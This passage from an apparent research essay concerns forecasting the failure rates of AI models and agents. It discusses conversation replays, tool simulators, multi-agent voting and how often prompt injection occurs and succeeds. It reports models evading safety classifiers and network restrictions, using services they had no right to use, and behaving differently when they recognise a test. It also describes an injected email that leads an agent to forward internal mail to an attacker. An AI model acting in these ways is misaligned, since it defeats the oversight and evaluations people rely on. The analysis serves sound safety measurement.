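Outside auditors also can't usually see a model's reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they look for deception, since it can show that the model knew a statement was false. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's study, which covers five models, and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper by Williams and colleagues, which covers only three. The differing sets of models explain why the averages differ between the two. The second increase was not statistically significant. The error grew more in some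 categories than in others, and it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

The forecasts were much worse for failures related to agents' work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done, were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times, because that average covers eight categories and these are six of them. The two figures may use different kinds of average, in which case a few very large errors could account for most of the 37. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse for these failures, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The comparison also used ChatGPT's production rates, so it doesn't show how well public chats would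 predict failures in a coding agent.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing high-stakes misbehaviour in invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

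This suggests that a deliberately difficult test can rank models in nearly the same order as ordinary conversations do, even if it can't predict how often they fail. Sheahan and Carroll propose that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect everyday faults such as poor instruction-following. Newer models may also do better on both. The study had no production data from the other companies, so it can't show whether either ranking matches their real failure rates.

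### Failures that a replay can't show

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling, which would introduce the difficulties of importance sampling.

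The researchers' audit of a sample of 700,000 turns found no new kind of misalignment, so they predicted that none would occur in GPT-5.4's real traffic at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 turns or more. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Finding a new kind of failure usually takes more than one example, so the prediction assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the audit did find calculator hacking, but that failure was relatively common.

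A replay also doesn't show how users would respond to the new model, because each prefix contains the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them, and the new model adds only one more reply. If the new model tends to draw people into dependence over many messages, the replay will miss most of that process. This could partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate, though the replay's other faults may also explain it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. Old traffic also contains only the attacks that people tried on the old model, so it may not include a trick that works only on the new one.

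Replay forecasts can also be wrong when a model gains new abilities, because people will ask it to do things they never asked of its predecessor. Suppose a replay gives a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, which is exactly right for the old kinds of request. After release, 5% of turns are new kinds of request, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of them. The real rate is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 60 per 100,000, six times the forecast. A larger replay would not reduce this error, because the old conversations contain none of the new requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which all come from one series of models, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

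## What changes when the system is an agent that uses tools over many steps?

A chat model usually answers with one reply, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a task. A failure rate per action can therefore look far lower than the rate per task. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and a task takes 200 independent actions, the chance of at least one failure in the task is

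1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

That is 10 failures per 100,000 actions but about 2,000 failed tasks per 100,000.

An agent's actions are rarely independent, though. In every case in the table, the agent takes 200 actions per task, and on average one action in 10,000 is bad. The cases differ only in how the failures arise or what happens to them afterwards.

| Assumption | Tasks with at least one uncorrected failure |
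|---|---|
| Every action is independent | 2.0% |
| Failures occur only in one task in 100, on 1% of its actions | 0.9% |
| Each failure leads to four more in the same task | 0.4% |
| One task in 10,000 goes wrong at every action | 0.01% |
| Independent, but the agent repairs three-quarters of its failures | 0.5% |
| Independent, but a person blocks nine bad actions in ten | 0.2% |

If an agent averages 0.02 failures per task, at most 2% of tasks contain a failure, and the share is lower if several failures occur in the same task. Some clustering is likely, because an agent that has misread its instructions will probably act on the misreading more than once. So a laboratory can't convert a rate per action into a rate per task unless it knows how failures are distributed among tasks. It could avoid the problem by directly counting the tasks that contain a failure.

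Repair only helps if the failure is reversible. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email it has sent. A laboratory also has to decide whether to count repaired failures. In the fifth row, 2% of tasks contain a failure, but only 0.5% end with one.

How much human approval lowers the failure rate depends on what the agent asks about and how carefully people check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy. In the middle tier, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. One tier up, the agent asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, so it could make a confident mistake without asking anyone. If 60% of bad actions need approval and the reviewer blocks 90% of those, the failure rate per task falls from 2% to about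 0.9%. If the reviewer approves everything by reflex, it stays at 2%. Hsu and colleagues would treat approval logs that show this reflexive acceptance as evidence that the agent is not operating at its stated tier.

The spread of task lengths matters as well as the average. Suppose 90% of real tasks take 20 actions and the rest take 1,820, which also gives an average of 200. If failures are independent, about 1.8% of all tasks fail, and nine-tenths of those failures are in the long tasks. A test made up of only 20-action tasks would give a failure rate of 0.2%.

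### Failure rates of agents in use

Few companies publish failure rates for agents in real use, and the published rates have different denominators. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 during internal deployment and found that it occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to use a service it had no right to use. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained such behaviour. If a completion is one response from the model and a task takes 200 of them, the upper limit per task could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, depending on whether the bad completions are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. In OpenAI's replay of Codex work, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved severely in 0.063% of tasks. Because that figure falls within Anthropic's range, the two results don't show which company's agent misbehaves more often, even if both companies defined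 misbehaviour the same way.

Anthropic found no cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight in its monitoring. This is weaker evidence about evasion than about the other two, because a monitor would miss successful evasion.

Companies more often publish how much they use agents than how often those agents fail. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the payments company Stripe that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans. To calculate a failure rate, Stripe would also have to count the changes that reviewers rejected and the merged changes that later caused problems.

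An agent's failure rate also depends on how a company sets the agent up. Hsu and colleagues define a deployment by the model version, its surrounding software, its tools, its credentials and the environment it runs in. An agent with read-only access to a test system carries a different risk from the same agent with access to live accounts. Adding a tool can also invalidate an earlier measurement of the failure rate.

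### Replaying work that depends on the outside world

Replaying a chat mostly requires the text of the conversation. An agent's next action may also depend on the contents of a repository, an inbox or a database, which have usually changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding the old state exactly may be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

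Their solution is to have another language model, the tool simulator, write the result that each tool call would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees, drawn at random from runs for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and GPT-5.4 also acted as the simulator. The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

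- The record of the original run. If the new model makes a call that the old one made, it can get the same result. The record also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.
- A copy of the codebase as it was at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need a network or other outside state.
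- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up. The judge could spot poor simulations, and over eight rounds the researchers alternately improved the simulator's instructions and the judge's.

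A score near 50% doesn't guarantee accurate failure rates, because failures may depend on rare events that hardly affect the score. Suppose the agent gets an "access denied" error in one real run in a thousand, but the simulator always grants access. The simulation would miss every failure that starts with that error, yet the score would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points, even if the judge noticed every such case.

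Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates directly and found that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs, each category of misbehaviour was about as common as in employees' real work. This is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model that repeats its own earlier calls can get the recorded results, while a new model may make calls that have no recorded result. They published predictions for GPT-5.5 but no real rates to compare them with. OpenAI reported that misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol rose similarly in replays and in real use, which is encouraging, but without figures we can't tell how accurate the forecast rates were. The evidence also comes from one company's programmers, so we can learn little from it about agents that handle email or payments.

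### Recognising a test

A red-team scenario for an agent often looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to check the model's original reasoning, one for statements that the model was in an alignment test and another for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

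| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
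| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Replayed conversations therefore look almost exactly like real ones on these measures. The judgements seemed to depend mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real agent work might contain more of these cues than chats do, so 5.4% may be too low a baseline for a coding agent.

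The averages also hide large differences between tests. Almost all of the 26.8% comes from one scenario about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of runs. The model never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A laboratory that tracked only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

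Methods that read a model's internal state have not yet been shown to detect reliably when it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real chats better than chance. But on individual prompts, the strength of the signal hardly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a "§" to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping the subject out of its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal state reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. The model reacted mostly to exam questions, marking 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge test but at most 0.2% on two tests of agents, so the experiment doesn't settle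 how well such methods would work on agents.

### Does recognition change what the model does?

When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if recognition changes the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues had monitors judge how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in tests for scheming, 72.7 in tests for cheating and 0.08 in real traffic. However, these scores are the monitors' interpretations of the model's written reasoning. To establish that recognition changes behaviour, an experiment has to change whether the model believes it is being tested and observe the effect.

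A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing its safety. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, chose 55 harmful requests that had often led Qwen3-32B to mention being tested, and gave it each one 500 times. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought someone was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% when it thought someone was testing its safety. If compliance counts as failure, a result based only on runs where the model suspected a safety test would understate its failure rate in the other runs by a factor of about three (20.2%, compared with 65.3% when it mentioned no test and 57.4% when it suspected a capability test).

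Part of that difference could arise because more alarming requests provoke both suspicion of a test and refusal. To test for causation, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned it. The refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher when the sentence was about a safety test than when it was about a test of following complex instructions. One passage in the paper reverses the direction, but the abstract and discussion both report the direction given here. The experiment compares two beliefs about a test, so it doesn't give a correction factor for ordinary use.

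Other experiments use steering, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activations while it writes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing signals of evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than tests suggest, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attackers. Tests would understate the real failure rate only under the first explanation.

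Steering experiments on other models are just as hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering one model toward awareness reduced its measured bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing awareness left the bias almost unchanged. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its unsteered answers, so there may have been little to suppress. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies neurons involved in both awareness and refusal, so adjusting them could directly change how often a model refuses, even if its awareness of being tested stayed the same.

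Several studies find that awareness of being tested has little effect on models' behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. But a model that doesn't mention testing in its reasoning may still behave differently when tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in ordinary use. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, one model still used the style more often in tests by 7.0 percentage points, and another by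 65.3 points.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that models sometimes misbehave because they infer that safety researchers want an interesting result. When the researchers told models that they were in deployment, the models still classed between 15% and 55% of conversations as evaluations. Misbehaviour in a supposedly unmonitored scenario might therefore be a performance for the experimenters, in which case the failure rate would overstate what happens in real use. The evidence is indirect, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that one of their main arguments assumes a scheming model would always act on its recognition of a test. If a model cheats in tests because it expects an automatic grader, it has less reason to cheat where there isn't one, so measured cheating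 rates could also be too high.

Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's failure rate, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the test and the purpose the model infers for the test. If recognition could change the rate by up to a factor of three in either direction, a measured rate of 3% would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from 1% to 9% when the model doesn't recognise a test. Repeating the test would not narrow that range. When a model can recognise nearly every run as a test, a laboratory has too few unrecognised runs for comparison and needs a different kind of test.

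More plausible tasks may make agents less likely to suspect they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios where agents might misbehave, and most of the models almost never mentioned being tested. Awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

### When several agents share the work

Some systems divide a task among several agents or have them check one another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the HIP-LLM method from single models to such systems. The extended method estimates each agent's failure rate for every kind of demand, combines the rates according to how the system works, and weights the results by the operational profile.

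The profile itself can be uncertain. If m of the M tasks in a log are of a certain kind, the method puts their expected share between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight given to prior opinion. For the office agent, take s = 2 and a log of 1,000 tasks, one of which contains hostile content. The hostile share is then between 0.1% and 0.3%. With a 20% failure rate on those tasks, they add between 20 and 60 failures per 100,000. With 1,000 hostile tasks in a log of a million, the range almost disappears. The formula covers only disagreement about the prior, so the chance that a small log is unrepresentative adds further uncertainty.

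The researchers' case study is a system that reads a regulator's web page about a chemical and lists its official hazard statements. Three different models read the same page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority of them report. Such a vote fails if at least two models make the same mistake, or if the software that combines their answers fails. If the chance of a combining failure is v and the chance that at least two models fail is Φ, the system fails with probability

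v + (1 − v)Φ

This can't be lower than v, no matter how many agents the designers add. The formula counts any two failures as a failed vote, even if the models omitted different statements, so it tends to overestimate how often votes fail.

Each model read pages for nine substances ten times. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that 80% of real requests would concern substances with more than one hazard statement. The voting estimate in the table assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the combining software fails.

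| System | Failures in the tests | Estimated failure rate per substance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, estimated from the separate results | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting was much better than relying on the worst model, but not clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. If the combining software failed on 5% of requests, the estimate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini. In the tests, the vote corrected 36 of 37 failures by individual models. The exception came when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The other two models then had to agree, but one of them had left out a statement. The formula doesn't include this kind of failure, which tests of the system's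 separate parts would miss.

The two voting estimates overlap, but they use the same test runs, so their agreement doesn't show that the method can predict new failures. The ranges are also too narrow because ten readings of one page were counted as ten independent tests. Counting each substance once gives ranges of 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 41% for the vote, which are too uncertain to rank the two.

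The models also made their mistakes on different substances. If the failures had been independent, Gemini and Qwen would have both failed on the same substance about three times, but they never did. Tunctürk and colleagues consider this weak evidence about correlation because there were so few substances. An attack could make the models fail together, since all three read the same page and one hidden instruction might mislead them all.

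Agents that work on separate tasks can also fail together if they run on the same platform. Hsu and colleagues give as examples a compromised tool in a shared catalogue and a template that gives every new agent too much access. Either fault would affect all the agents at once. A month without failures across 1,000 such agents is therefore much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the same record from 1,000 independent systems, because a shared fault that had not yet occurred would be missing from every agent's record.

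## How should real attackers be counted in an expected failure rate?

For failures that attackers cause, the stratified formula reduces to one product:

expected compromises = N × a × s

The expected number of compromised tasks is N × a × s, where N is the number of tasks, a is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and s is the chance that such an attack succeeds. Suppose an agent receives 10 million tasks a day. If 1 task in 100,000 contains hidden hostile instructions, the agent meets 100 attacks a day. If 1% of those succeed, attackers compromise one task a day, which is a deployment failure rate of 0.01 per 100,000 tasks.

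A red team can at best measure s, but the expected failure rate depends just as much on a. The table gives the expected number of compromises per day for 10 million tasks.

| Tasks that meet an attack | Attacks met per day | If 0.1% succeed | If 1% succeed | If 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

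If 1% of attacks succeed, there could be one compromise every ten days or ten a day, depending on how common attacks are.

### How often do agents meet hidden instructions?

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Anthropic describes an agent that reads hidden text in one email while summarising an inbox, then forwards a month of internal messages to the attacker.

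In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common prompt injections are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then reviewed the matches. More than half were something else, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were on 9,676 pages (about 1 in 124,000) and 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about 1 in 87,000).

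Those shares are close to the 1 in 100,000 in the example, but they count pages and hosts, not tasks. An agent that read ten random pages per task would meet an injection in about 1 task in 12,000. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. But the search would have missed injections in images, in other languages or in unfamiliar wording, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A crawl of public pages also contains no email or private documents.

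Most of these injections are not attacks in the usual sense. Site operators put 81% of them on their own sites. The researchers also classified a larger set of about 15,400 injections, including results from two other search tools. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. Many others only tried to make a model produce nonsense.

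*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a similar search, in which Google's Gemini model sorted the matches by intent and people checked the results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few were attempts to steal data or delete files, which Google judged unsophisticated. Google gives no overall rate, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year.

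Neither study measures how often deployed agents encounter attacks. Anthropic runs detectors on tool call results in many of its products, so it could count the tasks they flag, but no company appears to have published such a count.

### Matching the frequency to the success rate

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found work. They had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. Models obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. Small models did worst, at 8.0% on plain text, while commercial closed models averaged 0.6% over all formats. Some of the low rates are misleading, because about a quarter of the raw responses caused an error, mostly by being too long for the model. The test also gave every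 injection equal weight, regardless of how many pages it appeared on, and measured what models wrote rather than what an agent would do.

With those cautions, ten million tasks a day that each read ten random pages would encounter roughly 800 injections. If 0.6% of those succeeded, that would be about five a day, and most would only spoil a summary.

Success rates are far higher for carefully built attacks. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to tune each attack against a stand-in agent before trying it on others. The attacks succeeded about 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether the attacker was the user or an outsider. The attacks and simulated environments took over 16,000 hours of expert time.

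A laboratory should treat each kind of attacker as a separate stratum, because the frequency and success rate it multiplies have to be for the same attacks. Multiplying the 800 injections by 25% would wrongly combine the frequency of crude injections with the success rate of expert ones, giving 200 compromises a day, 40 times the first estimate.

Skilled attackers can account for much of that sum even if they are rare. Suppose an agent meets 100 crude attacks a day, of which 0.5% succeed, and one skilled attack a day, which succeeds half the time. Each kind causes one compromise every two days on average. A laboratory that collected a few dozen real attacks would probably see only the crude kind, and would then underestimate the total by half.

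The web studies also don't cover the systems where agents may be most vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found that attacks worked more often in simulated email, messaging and calendar systems than in payment and shopping systems. A low rate of injections on web pages is therefore weak evidence that a company's agent can safely read customers' email.

### What do the published success rates count?

Some system cards now give success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,804 attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. The estimated chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

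An attacker who sends one email to each of many inboxes gets one attempt per agent, so the one-attempt rate is the natural value for s. Using the 15-attempt rate would overstate the number of compromises by a factor of ten or more, unless the attacker can test 15 attacks on a copy of the agent and send only the best one.

A laboratory can't work out the one-attempt success rate from the rate for many attempts, because attempts aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the 63% rate would imply a one-attempt rate of about 1%, roughly a fifth of the measured rate.

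Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. The next table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are detectors for injected instructions, plus a check on the agent's actions in the browser test.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken at least once, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken at least once, safeguards on |
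|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical desktop, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, professional red teamers' attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests use the same 40 scenarios, so only the attacker changed. Without safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded six times as often against Fable 5.1 and 34 times as often against Opus 5, where its success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker reversed that ranking. A laboratory can't use a fixed multiplier to correct for a stronger attacker if the increase differs this much between models.

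The figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect the older Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety classifier diverted most coding requests to that model. Every successful coding attack was on a diverted request. The overall rate is still the relevant one for users, since their requests would be diverted in the same way, but it could change if Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

Anthropic describes the threat model for Shade as deliberately permissive. Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk being detected each time they try. Shade's success rates are therefore too high to use as s for ordinary attackers.

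Different companies' figures are even harder to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, or a failure rate of 3.7%, while Anthropic reported a 31.5% success rate for attacks on a browser agent. These figures don't show which company's agent is safer, because OpenAI used known attacks on one kind of system, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses in 129 browser environments.

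### The objection that attackers adapt

Even exact values of a and s might not stay correct for long. Attackers change their methods when they fail, share the ones that work and attack more when the rewards are greater, so they tend to end up exploiting whatever the laboratory has overlooked.

The competitions provide some evidence of this. Models that participants targeted usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not in the contest, because participants tailored their attacks to the targeted models. Anthropic now leaves those models out to make its comparisons fairer. But a new model that rarely fails against old attacks could fail more often once attackers start working on it.

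The frequency of attacks can also depend on their success rate. An attacker who gains v from each success and pays c for each attempt profits only if s × v exceeds c. Suppose the number of attacks rises in proportion to s. If s doubles from 1% to 2% in the first example, a doubles too, and the agent suffers four compromises a day instead of one. Halving s would reduce compromises by three-quarters. A laboratory that assumed a constant attack frequency would therefore underestimate the benefit of a better defence.

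Giving an agent access to payments raises v without changing the model, so attacks could become more common while red-team results stayed the same. Google expects something like this, arguing that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that more capable agents are more valuable targets, and that attackers are using AI to make their work cheaper.

So far, the injections on the web have been fairly stable. Khodayari and colleagues found that 65% of the affected pages had already contained injections a year earlier, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. For this population, last month's frequency is probably a reasonable forecast of next month's. But people who leave a prank on a website have little reason to improve it, so we can't infer from their stability that attacks by criminals who stand to make money will be stable too.

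### Naming the attacker and measuring effort

One can answer the objection by reporting a rate that applies only to a stated attacker. For example, with safeguards on, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 12.80% of its attempts at coding scenarios. That result stays true whatever other attackers do later and requires no estimate of a, but for the same reason it is not an expected failure rate.

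Another approach is to calculate a worst case. The agent in the first example faces 100 attacks a day, so it would be compromised 100 times a day if every attack succeeded. This bound depends on the number of attacks but not on the attackers' skill. It's too pessimistic to be of much use unless attacks are rare or successful ones do little harm.

An attacker with enough attempts will often succeed eventually, so a red team can also measure how much work an attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use this measurement to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with help from an AI assistant.

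In their method, each red teamer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain against the time they spend. The developer doesn't ban red teamers' accounts. It adds the time that a ban would have cost, which a separate team estimates by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then calculates

risk = M × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where M is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards delay the attacker, so it takes longer to reach the same chance of success. The developer also estimates the risk if the assistant didn't exist and subtracts it, which leaves the risk that the assistant adds.

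Suppose 50 people a year make an attempt. With an unguarded assistant, each needs 40 days of work for a 10% chance of success and has no chance before then. If 20% of them are willing to work for 40 days, one attempt a year succeeds on average. If safeguards add 30 days and only 5% would work for 70 days, the average falls to one success every four years.

Clymer and colleagues account for attackers adapting by continuing the red teaming after release. Red teamers look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would, and the developer updates the estimate when evading the safeguards becomes easier. Clymer and colleagues also simulate a worst case in which a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly becomes public. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit because attempts are slow. They assume the developer can respond within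 one month, which leaves a margin.

Nobody has validated this method against real outcomes. The developer in the safety case is hypothetical, and most of the inputs are expert judgements. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it's generally more helpful than no model. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it allows for attackers finding better methods but not for those methods attracting more attackers.

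The method would be difficult to apply to hijacked agents because an agent can send confidential data to an attacker within a single task, so there would not be a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

### Can anyone forecast what attackers will do?

Software security offers some evidence that attacks can be forecast. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, designed the first version to forecast exploitation within a year of a flaw's disclosure, while later versions forecast only the next 30 days. The inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, online mentions and whether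 anyone has published code that exploits the flaw (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025).

Unlike the misuse model, EPSS has been tested against real attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a version based on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts that performed 82% better as a classifier than earlier versions. It also did better than choosing flaws by severity score or from a US government list of exploited flaws. The comparison used efficiency and coverage, which *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines. Efficiency is the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that were prioritised. If a company prioritises 100 flaws, and attackers exploit 40 of those and 40 others, efficiency is 40% and coverage is 50%.

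These measures test whether EPSS can pick out the flaws that attackers will exploit. An expected failure rate also requires the scores to be accurate probabilities, so that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws scored at 10%. A system could rank flaws well even if all its probabilities were twice as high as they should be.

EPSS handles changing attackers by forecasting only 30 days ahead, recalculating scores every day and regularly retraining its model. Longer forecasts need stronger assumptions. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts a 30-day probability p into a one-year probability using 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), on the admittedly naive assumption that the score stays constant. A 1% chance in 30 days becomes 11.5% in a year, but the true chance could be much higher if someone published a working exploit in the second month.

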